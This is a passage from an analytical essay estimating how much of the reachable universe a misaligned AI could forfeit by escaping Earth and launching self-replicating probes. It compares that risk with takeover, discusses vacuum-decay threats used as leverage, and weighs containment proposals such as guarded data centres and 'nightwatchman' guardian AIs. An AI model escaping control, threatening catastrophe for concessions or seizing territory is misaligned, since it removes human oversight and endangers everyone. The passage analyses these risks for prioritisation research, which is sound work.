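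An early fleet would also insure against the loss of Earth. Suppose the aligned fleet leaves in year 50 and the rogue beam destroys Earth in year 70. Under the earlier formula, the fleet still reaches three-quarters of the distant galaxies first, and it can settle them if its probes need no further help from home. The aligned civilization would keep most of its territorial share but lose everyone who had stayed on Earth.

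### Weapons that one settlement could use on everyone

The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, whom Stone quotes in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, imagines one civilization sending out a self-replicating probe whose descendants turn stars into lasers and fire on every planet that shows signs of technology. Stross argues that this "only has to happen once" to keep the galaxy free of interplanetary civilizations for as long as stars shine.

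Stone agrees, and argues that offence must win in the end. He can't think of any defence against a probe that studies its opponent's defences and redesigns itself to beat them. He also points out that countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He admits that most people he has discussed this with disagree.

Stross's lasers would be most dangerous to civilizations that appear after the probes have spread. Such a civilization starts on a planet, an easy target, and the probes can destroy it before it learns to hide. One that had already spread across the galaxy in moving habitats would be the prepared defender Millidge describes. Stone concedes part of this in a footnote, writing that a single system releasing such a probe may be no threat to a galactic civilization if star systems are easy to defend.

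Stone had changed his mind about much of this by the time of *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026). He now thinks physics probably favours the defence, though he can't say by how much. He suggests that massive debris fields around star systems could destroy anything approaching at close to light speed. He also thinks self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to stop, unless somebody releases them into uninhabited space and they have time to grow in power. A rogue launch meets that condition, so his new view is less reassuring in this case. How much time the probes get depends on the response delay.

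Defences would not help against vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it is not, a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one, and that region would expand at the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached. In his first post, Stone guessed that there was a 50% chance that vacuum decay could happen. He gave a 20% chance to strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

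A commenter on that post replied that any civilization capable of interstellar travel would already have superintelligent AI guarding its territory. Outsiders with the same technology would have no advantage there, and backups elsewhere could replace whatever they destroyed. Stone answered that the first interstellar mission might leave before anyone had built a superintelligence. He also doubted that anyone could defend against vacuum decay. The commenter's backups would not help in that case, since the expanding region of decay would destroy them too.

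The size of the rogue share hardly matters under such dangers. If vacuum decay is possible, a lineage confined to one star system could start it as easily as one that held a billion galaxies, provided a single star supplied enough energy. Stone lists the energy needed as an open question. Starting it near the Milky Way in the next few million years would destroy almost the whole reachable universe, because the destruction would travel at light speed, which defines what is reachable. Fleets already on their way would not escape, since one flying at 99% of light speed would need a head start of roughly 170 million years to reach the edge before the destruction did.

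A rogue colony that fled almost to the edge of the reachable universe before starting the decay could destroy very little of it, just as fugitives there could settle very little. The rogue lineage is therefore most dangerous in its early years near home, when the aligned civilization has the best chance of catching it.

The rogue lineage would also need a motive to trigger vacuum decay, since an AI that wants territory would destroy its own in doing so, along with everyone else's. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI might also threaten vacuum decay to win concessions, and the threat could work even if the AI would rather not carry it out. Stone now puts the chance that such galaxy-wide dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day".

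### How security of claims changes the loss

Very few people have put a number on defence dominance. The best-known estimate comes from a reader's comment on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether good values would lose to "locusts", meaning agents that only want to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. The commenter thought that defence dominance was about 80% likely, and therefore that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the value in expectation.

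When asked why, the commenter argued that reaching distant places quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets there first can use a small fraction of the resources on defence and hold off anyone who doesn't use far more. The commenter also raised a serious counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge. A civilization would then have to give them up to be safe, so its defence would take a lot of resources too.

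The 20% is the chance that claims are insecure, multiplied by a total loss. To apply it to a rogue launch, the territory that the rogue lineage keeps when claims are secure has to go in as well. Let d be the probability of defence dominance, s the rogue share at first settlement, and q the chance that the rogue lineage takes everything if claims are not secure. The expected loss is then

ds + (1 − d)q

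The table applies this to four shares from the previous section. The last column uses the commenter's 80% for d and the assumption in the commenter's arithmetic that the aligned civilization loses everything whenever claims are insecure.

| Rogue share at first settlement | Loss if claims last | Loss if the larger side later takes everything | Expected loss with d = 80% and q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
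| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% or 100%, at even odds | 60% |
| 94% | 94% | 100% | 95% |

The last column overstates the loss for small shares if strength decides the war. A rogue lineage with one galaxy in 10,000 would be unlikely to conquer the other 9,999, so offence dominance would help the aligned civilization, which could retake the lost galaxy. If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the territory, q would equal s and the expected loss would be s whatever the value of d, though offence dominance would make the outcome more extreme.

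Another reader of Carlsmith's talk argues that a launch may be impossible to undo whether offence or defence dominates. If offence dominates, separate branches of civilization may later fight wars that destroy them. If defence dominates and one branch creates suffering on a vast scale, no other branch can fight a just war to end it. Secure borders therefore protect an aligned civilization but also prevent it from intervening in rogue territory. If it cares what happens there, its loss can exceed the rogue lineage's share.

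The commenter's 80% also excludes vacuum decay, because it gives nobody any resources to hold. The commenter put the chance that some agent could cause it at around 40%, based on what well-informed people had reported. Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue lineage able to cause it had a one-in-twenty chance of ever doing so while most of the reachable universe was still in range. That would add about two percentage points to the expected loss, which is about 200 times the territory of a lineage that had taken only 0.01% of the distant universe.

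## What the territorial share leaves out

In the earlier example of a star 10 light-years away and probes at half the speed of light, the rogue lineage gets a quarter of the distant galaxies if the aligned civilization takes 50 years to respond. The aligned civilization may lose more than a quarter of what it could have had, because the race uses up some of the territory it wins. Aliens might have taken some of the same galaxies anyway. The rogue lineage might do something worthwhile or something terrible with its quarter.

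### What the race burns

The best-known argument that a race would be wasteful is in economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson considers settlers who land at a star, gather resources for a while and then launch many small craft, which he calls seeds, toward stars further out. Whoever lands first owns the star, because property rights would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of light speed.

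A colony must launch a certain number of seeds for one, on average, to survive the trip. If colonies at the outer edge of settlement launched more than that, they would multiply. Some could then launch earlier with fewer seeds, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This would continue until each colony at the edge used everything it had gathered to launch just enough seeds for one to survive on average. If one seed in a million survives, the colony loses 999,999 seeds for every star it gains.

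The argument needs many generations of independent colonies with varied goals. A rogue lineage might have little variety in its goals, since an AI can copy itself exactly. Sandberg adds that ships able to fly straight to distant galaxies would settle everything in a few generations, leaving little time for selection. Hanson also expects settlers to leave a lot behind. Those who fall behind the edge hurry to catch up instead of starting slow projects, leaving whole regions with "large amounts of unused resources". An aligned civilization could use those later.

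A participant in an online forum discussion defended Hanson's conclusion with a simpler model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They burn amounts c₁ and c₂ of their own halves, and each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. The first player ends up with

(0.5 − c₁) + c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

If one player burns a quarter of a galaxy, the other does best to burn a quarter too. Each therefore burns half its starting stock, gets half of the second galaxy, and finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy. Each would have had a whole galaxy if they had agreed on an even split beforehand, so the race destroys a quarter of their combined resources.

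By the same formula, the two players together burn half the value of any prize, as long as they have that much to burn. But if the prize is the 20 billion galaxies within reach and each player starts with one star, they can burn at most two stars between them. The loss becomes large only if they compete in rounds and burn what they won in one round to win the next. If the settled region doubled in each round, the total burned would approach half of everything they settled.

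Another participant used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources, but now puts the chance at about 30%. One reason is that Hanson never estimates the fraction lost, which could be less than a millionth. If settlers used all the galaxy's starlight for the 100,000 years that light takes to cross it, they would use about one part in 100,000 of the light each Sun-like star emits in its lifetime, and less than a hundred-millionth of the energy in its mass. The participant also stresses that nobody has a strong argument either way.

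According to the paper on the two-player model, the waste could be much larger under either of two conditions. The first is that settlers can turn a star's mass into energy quickly, for example by feeding it to small black holes. The second is that ships cannot fly straight across the universe. Settlers in each new region would then see tempting targets just beyond it and have a reason to burn the resources they had.

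*Relativistic Colonization* predicts a bleaker outcome, in which competing probes burn a large part of the reachable resources, perhaps most of them, as rocket fuel. The probes gather fuel in flight, so they must bring it up to their own speed and throw other matter backwards. The faster they fly, the more matter they need for the same usable energy. A commenter objected that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little gain.

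The commenter is right that extra speed adds little to what both sides can reach together. The faster probe needs about 3.5 times as much launch energy and can reach only about 3% more matter. But over a billion light-years it arrives 9 million years sooner, which is enough to win every galaxy on the way. Rivals therefore have a reason to keep increasing their probes' speed until they reach the speed ceiling, even when the increase adds almost nothing to the total.

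In Sandberg's report, the energy needed to reach top speed is tiny compared with the territory it opens up, so the report does not support the view that large-scale settlement would waste significant resources. He allows exceptions for extra probes that a group might send through a dangerous stretch of space, or to improve its chances against a rival due at almost the same time.

He also warns that settlers who lose contact before agreeing on rules could waste a great deal by using resources too early. He bases this on a paper he wrote with Armstrong and Milan Ćirković. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe will go on cooling for a very long time. A civilization that wants to run as many computations as possible should therefore wait. They estimate that failing to wait can reduce the number of computations by a factor of 10³⁰.

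At that rate, using a resource early is almost as bad as destroying it, but this affects only the resources the civilization uses early. If it used up a tenth of its territory on early defence, it could still save the rest. It would lose nearly everything only if its claims were so insecure that saving was pointless.

In the example, the aligned civilization keeps 75% of the distant universe if the race burns a millionth of the civilization's holdings, and 56% if it burns a quarter of them. Only waste that would not have happened otherwise counts against the rogue launch, and rival groups on Earth might have raced each other for the same galaxies anyway. A commenter on *Relativistic Colonization* concluded that people should try to avoid developing powerful space technology before a single authority can coordinate its use.

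### What aliens would have taken anyway

In 2021 Hanson and several colleagues proposed that the universe contains "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a large fraction of light speed and visibly change the volume they control. They started from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. Small stars shine for trillions of years, so if their planets can support life, most civilizations should arise far in the future. Humanity's early date would be less surprising if grabby civilizations soon filled the universe and left no room for latecomers. In that case probes from Earth would eventually run into them.

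The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* rebuilt the calculation and found that the answer depends on how people should reason from their own existence. The self-sampling assumption, which Hanson's team implicitly used, treats humanity as a random pick from the civilizations that actually exist. It gives about an 85% chance that no grabby civilization will ever share the region that Earth can affect, though that figure would fall sharply if planets around small stars turned out to be habitable. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist, and it makes it almost certain that another civilization will share the region.

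Olson's 2020 paper uses the self-indication assumption. Let x be the average number of expanding civilizations that would have reached a typical galaxy by now if none had blocked another. The chance that none has reached it is e^(−x). Olson starts by giving every order of magnitude of x equal weight. He then raises the weight of large values because they imply more civilizations like ours, and lowers it because a large x would probably have left no room for us. The resulting probability density is also e^(−x), so the fraction of the universe already claimed is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%.

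Other civilizations could already be expanding without anyone on Earth having seen them, because a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the first light from its expansion. Olson calculates that if all of them expand at a fraction v of light speed, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − v³.

His earlier paper on colliding civilizations shows how much a latecomer can still claim if it starts expanding when it sees another civilization begin to expand. The boundary between them curves around the latecomer because the other civilization has already covered part of the distance. The last column of the table applies his volume formula to a competitor seen 3 billion light-years away.

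| Speed of both civilizations | Chance that at least one is visible from Earth | Share of its uncontested territory that a latecomer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 88% | 35% |
| 90% | 27% | 6% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.6% |

Fast neighbours would therefore take the most and be the hardest to see coming. An empty sky is weak evidence against them.

Galaxies that aliens reach before any probe from Earth are lost to the aligned civilization whether or not a rogue launch happens. The rogue lineage and the aligned civilization divide only the galaxies that probes from Earth reach first. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a world with about 150 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe. In that world, probes from Earth are first to 31% of the reachable universe, and the rogue lineage's quarter of that is about 8% of the whole. In a more crowded world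 with 7,000 grabby civilizations, those figures fall to 0.1% and 0.025%. Even then, Earth's part would almost certainly include the Laniakea Supercluster, which contains at least 100,000 galaxies.

The absolute loss falls as k increases, but the aligned civilization still loses a quarter of what it could have had. The aliens in these models are at least hundreds of millions of light-years away, so they cut off both lineages at about the same distance and do not change how the two divide what is left.

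The amount forfeited changes if the aligned civilization would have stayed home. A 2019 forum analysis estimated that probes from Earth would get 5% of the reachable universe on average, and that aliens would eventually have occupied 64% of that 5% without them. These averages give extra weight to worlds that contain more copies of humanity, and they assume expansion at 80% of light speed.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a forum post, turns this idea into two hypotheses. The first is that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them. The second is that they would create about as much value per unit of resource as humanity would. A later post in the series gives a best guess that others would recover 84% of what humanity would have claimed, and a conservative estimate of 64%. Both figures assume a theory of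 choice in which a person decides on behalf of every exact copy of themselves in the universe. If people count only what their own choice causes, the writer finds the first hypothesis mostly false. In a reply quoted in the introductory post, Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone.

If both hypotheses were true, the universe would lose little from human extinction, because others would put the same galaxies to similar use. This would not be true of a rogue launch. On the 2019 figures, if humanity died out without launching anything, aliens would claim about 3.2 of the 5 percentage points that Earth could have claimed. If a rogue lineage filled that territory first, aliens would get none of it unless they could take it by force. Anyone who values alien futures therefore has a reason to regard a rogue launch as worse than extinction without one.

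That reason is weaker if aliens have had similar accidents with AI. Olson thinks this is possible even if most alien species have no interest in expanding. Some of the galaxies that aliens would have taken might then have gone to the aliens' own rogue lineages.

### What the rogue lineage does with its share

Counting the rogue lineage's quarter as a complete loss assumes that nothing it does there matters to anyone else. Let r be the value of a unit of rogue territory compared with a unit of aligned territory, as the aligned civilization judges it. With s as the rogue share and w as the fraction that the race wastes, the total value is

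(1 − s)(1 − w) + sr

and the loss is whatever this falls short of 1. If the race wastes nothing, the loss is s(1 − r).

| What rogue territory is worth | r | Total value with a 25% rogue share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as aligned territory | 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| As bad as aligned territory is good | −1 | 50% | 50% |
| Three times as bad | −3 | 0% | 100% |
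| Ten times as bad | −10 | −175% | 275% |

When r is negative, a lineage can do great damage with a small share. One that held 0.01% of the distant universe but made it a thousand times as bad as aligned territory is good would reduce total value about as much as one that took 10% and left it empty.

For r to be positive, the AI would have to create minds whose lives go well or happen to share some of its makers' values. People who compare human and alien futures disagree about how far values would converge, and the case of an AI built on Earth is just as uncertain. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the same forum post, notes that beings with values unrelated to ours would tend to create less value but also less disvalue, though he suspects the difference may not be large. Brian Tomasik points out that minds modelled on humans might contain more of what humans recognize as suffering, because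 their architecture would be more familiar.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that an AI that promotes suffering, or something that involves a lot of suffering, is much worse than one that promotes something without value. An AI could also cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that expanding civilizations may simulate others to learn how their neighbours behave. A rogue AI with an aligned civilization next door would have that motive, and it would already know a good deal about humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, could simulate 10²⁹ human lives every second. A lineage that used a trillionth of those resources to predict its neighbours would simulate about a million times as many lives each second as there have been people in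 history. If those lives were bad, r could be well below zero even for an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

When r is negative, the aligned civilization would prefer the rogue lineage to be wasteful, because matter the rogues burn as fuel cannot later support suffering minds.

### Trade between the lineages

Two lineages that cannot profitably conquer each other might still bargain. According to the 2019 forum analysis, swapping resources would probably add little to what either side already has, and it would be more promising to offer another civilization something in return for changing its behaviour, such as giving some equivalent of anaesthetic to the minds it experiments on.

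The Center on Long-Term Risk models trades between civilizations by supposing that one can spend some of its own resources to get another to do x times as much good as those resources would have done. The first civilization gains whenever x is more than 1. Under one assumption about how x varies, x is more than 1 in 37% of the other civilizations' territory and at least 2 in 14%. Under a more generous assumption, the figures are 90% and 82%. All of these are illustrative, because nobody knows what the other civilizations would accept.

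Suppose the rogue lineage in the example holds its quarter of the distant universe with r at −1, and the suffering is a by-product of its most productive methods. It could avoid the suffering with methods that reduce its output by 10%. The aligned civilization offers it another 3% of the distant universe if it switches everywhere. The rogue lineage would then hold 28%, which would produce as much as 25.2% did under the old methods, slightly more than its original quarter did. The aligned civilization would hold 72% and the rogue territory would no longer contain suffering, so the total loss would fall from 50% to 28%.

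The arrangement depends on the aligned civilization checking that the rogue lineage has switched, across billions of galaxies and using reports that are millions or billions of years old. It also gives the rogue lineage a reason to create suffering, or threaten to, so that it can collect the payment. The aligned civilization could refuse to pay for anything its rival would not have done for its own reasons, but it would need to know what those reasons were.

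A treaty to divide the galaxies would avoid the waste in the two-player model, but the time needed to negotiate makes one hard to reach. A signal takes 20 years to travel to a star 10 light-years away and back. In the example, the aligned civilization loses 2.5 percentage points of the distant universe for each year it delays its launch, so it could lose half by waiting for one reply. To avoid that loss, it would have to send its fleet first and negotiate while the ships were on their way.

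## What the size of the loss implies for priorities

How much to spend on preventing a rogue launch depends on more than the share of the reachable universe it would forfeit. Let p be the probability of a launch, s the share it forfeits, and V the value of the reachable universe to the aligned civilization. The expected loss is psV. If one unit of time or money removes a fraction f of the risk, that unit is worth fpsV, and the next unit should go wherever this product is largest.

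The natural comparison is with a misaligned AI that takes over Earth. That AI takes the whole endowment, so s, the share lost, is 1. V, the value of the universe, is the same for both risks and cancels, so we can rank them without estimating it.

### A worked comparison with takeover

This example uses invented probabilities to show how the rule works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI tries to seize Earth, and that people defeat half of all such attempts. The chance of takeover is then 10%. If one in ten of the defeated AIs has already launched a probe, the chance of a rogue launch is 1%. Suppose the probe has a 40% chance of settling its first star, and that if it does, the rogue lineage takes half of the reachable universe. The expected loss from launches is 1% × 40% × 50%, or 0.2%. The expected loss from takeover is 10%, which is 50 times as large.

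| Case | Chance of takeover | Chance of a launch | Chance that a probe settles | Share forfeited | Expected loss from launches | Loss from takeover as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 1% | 40% | 50% | 0.2% | 50 |
| The AI sends ten probes and the response comes too late | 10% | 1% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 10 |
| People defeat nine attempts in ten | 2% | 1.8% | 40% | 50% | 0.36% | 6 |
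| People defeat nine attempts in ten, the AI sends ten probes and the response comes too late | 2% | 1.8% | 99% | 100% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

The launch risk is minor in the first row, and it is almost zero if the aligned fleet can leave before the rogue base is ready. It is comparable to the takeover risk only in the last row. Better defences on Earth bring the two risks closer together, because an AI that fails to take over may already have sent a probe. In the example, raising the defenders' success rate from 50% to 90% cuts takeovers by four-fifths but nearly doubles launches.

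A rogue launch can forfeit at most the whole reachable universe. If it is ten times less likely than takeover, its expected loss is at most a tenth as large, no matter how slow the response is. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore matters more than any detail of the race between the probes.

The fraction f could still change the ranking. Much of the work against takeover also prevents launches, since an AI that shares its makers' goals will attempt neither. If alignment research halved both risks in the first row, it would save 5 percentage points from takeover and 0.1 from launches, so the launch risk adds only 2% to the case for that research. Work aimed only at launches has just the smaller benefit to justify it, but could still be worthwhile if it is cheap, or if so few people have tried it that the first efforts achieve a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* rates the wider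 field "sometimes recommended" and considers the path to making an important difference much less clear than in some of its top areas.

### Other ways of counting the loss

The example counts every galaxy equally. Many people would not, because the billionth galaxy may add less to what they care about than the first. William MacAskill uses a similar intuition in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) to argue that rival countries should agree to share the gains from superintelligence. He thinks 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options give the same expected amount of pie, so his preference only makes sense if the last slices are worth less. A rogue launch resembles getting the smaller pie, and takeover resembles getting nothing.

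The table applies two kinds of diminishing returns to the shares from earlier cases. Value grows with the square root of resources in the first and with their logarithm in the second. The logarithmic scale runs from 0% for a single star to 100% for all 10²² stars.

| What the rogue lineage takes | Loss if value is proportional to resources | Loss under a square root | Loss under a logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
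| 25% | 25% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 94% | 94% | 76% | 5.6% |
| Everything outside the Milky Way | almost 100% | almost 100% | 48% |

The loss from takeover is 100% in every column. If value is logarithmic, the loss from takeover in the first example is about 1,800 times the loss from launches, instead of 50 times. Someone who holds this view should put nearly all their effort into keeping control of Earth and regard even a large rogue territory as a tolerable loss.

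Suffering makes both risks worse, but it does not by itself change their order. If rogue territory is ten times as bad as aligned territory is good, a takeover loses 11 times the value of the endowment and a launch loses 11 times the value of the share it takes, so the ratio stays at 50. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that calling a takeover bad for the long term means judging the AI's civilization to be worse than the human one, since the AI will probably build a civilization too. If that civilization were worth nine-tenths as much as a human one, both losses would shrink by nine-tenths and the ratio would still be 50.

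Suffering changes how a launch compares with dangers that leave the universe empty, such as a pandemic that kills everyone. If rogue territory is ten times as bad as aligned territory is good, the expected loss from launches in the first example rises from 0.2% to 2.2%, which equals the loss from a 2.2% chance of extinction with nobody to take humanity's place. A launch could also be worse per galaxy than a takeover, because a rogue lineage with a neighbour has a motive to simulate or threaten it. If rogue lineages created suffering at that rate only when they had a neighbour, and otherwise left their galaxies worthless, the expected loss from takeover would be about 4.5 times that from launches. The two losses would be equal if territory held beside a neighbour were 49 times as bad as aligned territory is good.

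### How far off a launch is

Nobody has built a probe that can copy itself, or an engine that could carry one to another star and stop it there. Even a ten-gram sail that cannot brake would need a laser about 100,000 times as powerful as today's strongest long-running lasers, by Bailer-Jones's 2026 figures.

Today's AI systems are also some way short of what a rogue launch would require. In July 2026, Scott Alexander described them as slightly misaligned but still easy enough to get useful work out of (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026)). His post introduces a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted decisively. Alexander's shorthand for the uncontrolled path is "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033". If he is right, the industry needed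 for a launch could appear within a few years of the AI that might misuse it.

Others find this far too quick. One reader of Jordan Stone's essay on competition in space said that today's space engineering is to the industry it would need as a medieval blacksmith is to a gigafactory. MacAskill reports that the officials who could govern space expansion don't discuss it seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is vanishingly unlikely.

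A launch is therefore not an immediate danger, but the number of missing parts is a poor guide to how much warning we would get, because the same AI-run industry could produce most of them at about the same time. That industry would also give the AI the means to take over Earth, which is another reason to expect takeover to be the larger risk.

### Whether the contest ends before anyone leaves

Stone thinks interstellar travel will do very little to decide who controls humanity's long-term future. He describes three stages at which one party could gain control. The first is a contest for Earth, which somebody might win with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. The second is a contest for the solar system, which the owner of a Dyson swarm would win. The contest moves on to the galaxy only if nobody wins the first two. He guesses that about 70% of the long-term future depends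 on the first stage, about 30% on the second, and almost none on the third.

His reasoning about the second stage relies on exponential growth. If one company invested $500 million in collectors that power the building of more collectors, and a rival noticed after four years, the rival would have to invest about $40 billion to catch up. He then imagines two parties who both want the universe, one sending a craft to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there and the other building a swarm around the Sun. He expects the second to win because it gets energy sooner and more cheaply. It could also block the lasers that drive its rival's craft.

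A rogue AI that fled would be making the first party's move, and the argument works well against it if the aligned civilization makes the second party's move. Stone thinks a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build and that reaching Alpha Centauri in much less than a century would be extremely hard. If the rogue probe took 100 years to arrive and 40 to rebuild, an aligned civilization that started its own swarm within 70 years of the launch would finish at least ten years before the rogue base was ready. By the earlier formula for dividing territory, a ten-year lead over a base as close as Alpha Centauri is enough to keep almost all of the distant universe if both sides' later probes fly equally fast, at half the speed of light or more.

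He fears that one company or country will use a Dyson swarm to take control of the future, so he wants caution over asteroid mining, self-replicating machines and solar power in space. But if governments took his advice and kept this industry small, they would need longer to respond to a rogue launch.

MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse attach more importance to the stars. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. MacAskill argues that once such launches are possible, the first division of star systems could last indefinitely if settled systems are easy to defend. Later trades and gifts would start from that division, so he thinks the method of allocation, such as an auction or first come, first served, would greatly influence who holds power in the long run.

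His concern is mainly with human owners, and the rule for comparing risks shows why. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that one company claims half of the reachable universe and uses it half as well as a fairer process would. The expected loss is 2.5%, more than ten times the loss from rogue launches in the first example. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the value of the best future humanity could achieve. Rogue launches would only just qualify, and only if good decisions could halve the 0.2% expected loss and the aligned civilization would otherwise have made the best possible use of the territory.

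Despite their different emphases, neither Stone nor MacAskill thinks the first successful starship decides the future by itself. Stone thinks whoever controls the Sun's energy has usually won by then, and MacAskill thinks the outcome depends mainly on who gets to launch and under what rules.

### An enforcing AI on every probe

Kokotajlo's team proposes some rules of this kind in *AI 2040*, the scenario Alexander was introducing. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China monitor each other's data centres, hold superintelligence back until 2040, and then plan the settlement of space together with superintelligent advisers. Alexander says the team moved the part about space to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off officials in Washington. One option in the supplement is to release 10% of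 space resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. People might have to wait before selling their share.

A staged release depends on the unreleased galaxies remaining unclaimed. A rogue base that launched in year 130 would reach most of them before anyone on Earth was entitled to claim them. The aligned civilization could avoid this by sending probes to hold the territory now and deciding later who owns it.

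One critic of the supplement worries that the way the rules divide the territory would make an accident more likely, which would raise p in the rule above. If wealth at the time of superintelligence turns into permanent ownership of galaxies, people have a reason to get as much of it as they can beforehand, including by fighting safety measures that might delay their gains.

The supplement also suggests in passing that every probe sent to another star carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that would stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. In August 2026, Forethought turned this into a full proposal. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people, and does nothing else.

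The proposal starts from the problem that, because of distance, a settled galaxy's neighbours might not learn of its conquest for millions of years, and each would prefer that somebody else punish the conqueror. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Even the nearest star is more than four years away by radio, so Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local.

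Each nightwatchman would stay stronger than anything else in its colony. It would monitor large industrial facilities and the building of new superintelligences, and no probe could leave without a copy of it. Its universal code would protect property and forbid destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also forbid wasteful racing and enforce contracts between distant galaxies, such as a promise to run a certain kind of mind in exchange for resources. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

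Forethought justifies these powers by the damage one colony could do to all the others. It cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with the most advanced technology possible could deliberately trigger vacuum decay.

The proposal has an obvious gap for a rogue launch, because a misaligned AI that slips away from Earth would not take a nightwatchman with it. Nightwatchmen would only stop the aligned civilization's own colonies from producing further rogue lineages. Forethought acknowledges that a rogue system might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived too late. The nightwatchman therefore has to be in place before anyone sends a probe that could outrun it, and nobody yet knows how capable such a probe would have to be.

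The guardians would also need to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all colonies and all time, to be far below one. If there are 10²² stars to guard, each guardian's chance of ever failing would have to be well under one in 10²². Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software might achieve this, but acknowledges that nobody can do so today.

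A single shared flaw is the hardest of the dangers to remove. If every nightwatchman had the same bug, every colony would have the same problem at once, and none would be strong enough to resist its nightwatchman. Forethought suggests building them to different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that each extra design adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance of losing everything. With a hundred independent designs, each guarding a hundredth of the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63%. If the harm stays inside the affected colonies, as with bad government, the expected loss is still 1% and a total loss becomes almost impossible. But if one colony could trigger vacuum decay, the chance of losing everything could be as high as 63%.

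The code itself might be bad. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, while rules that are too narrow or too easy to change would let somebody evade or rewrite them. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why anyone should fix the rules so early. The supplement concedes that superintelligences may have to work out what counts as torture or slavery. The reader argued that AIs able to do that could probably solve most other important philosophical problems with only slightly more time.

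Forethought proposes that the guardians accept updates from legitimate authorities, and perhaps switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has permanently separated the galaxies. Disasters could not spread between galaxies after that, though suffering inside a galaxy could continue. MacAskill's remedy for hasty decisions is to let new laws lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. This suits a parliament better than a guardian millions of light-years away, because news of a renewal would take millions of years to arrive.

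Some people will object to the surveillance whatever the code contains. Forethought agrees that no present government should have such power, and would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Anyone who could guarantee this would have solved most of the alignment problem, and would face a much smaller risk of a rogue launch.

### Preparing for a launch without settling too early

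The case for reflecting before settlement is very strong when nobody else is racing. MacAskill thinks people are not yet wise enough to decide how to use space resources, and wants to delay widespread settlement. Since a civilization without rivals loses about one part in 5 billion of its endowment each year, a thousand years of thought would make up for the delay if it improved the outcome by one part in 5 million. One reader of the nightwatchman proposal suggests also learning from experience, by increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and pausing after each step to see what went wrong. Reaching each person's share of a Dyson swarm would take about seven steps.

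Preventing launches fits this plan best, because it keeps everyone at home. In *AI 2040*, the most capable AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AI-run industry grows only in special zones that many countries inspect, so an escaped AI would have trouble building a starship unnoticed. The weak point is hidden hardware. *AI 2040* expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of the world's AI chips, and estimates that an AI running on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. These measures also protect against takeover.

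MacAskill suggests a much cheaper measure, a clause in new space laws or treaties that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks it could pass without much resistance. The clause would not bind a misaligned AI, but it would make any unapproved departure suspicious. Its low cost could make up for a small effect. If it removed 1% of the launch risk in the first example, it would save 0.002 percentage points. A programme that removed 1% of the takeover risk would save 0.1 points, but if that programme cost a thousand times as much as the clause, the clause would save 20 times as much per dollar.

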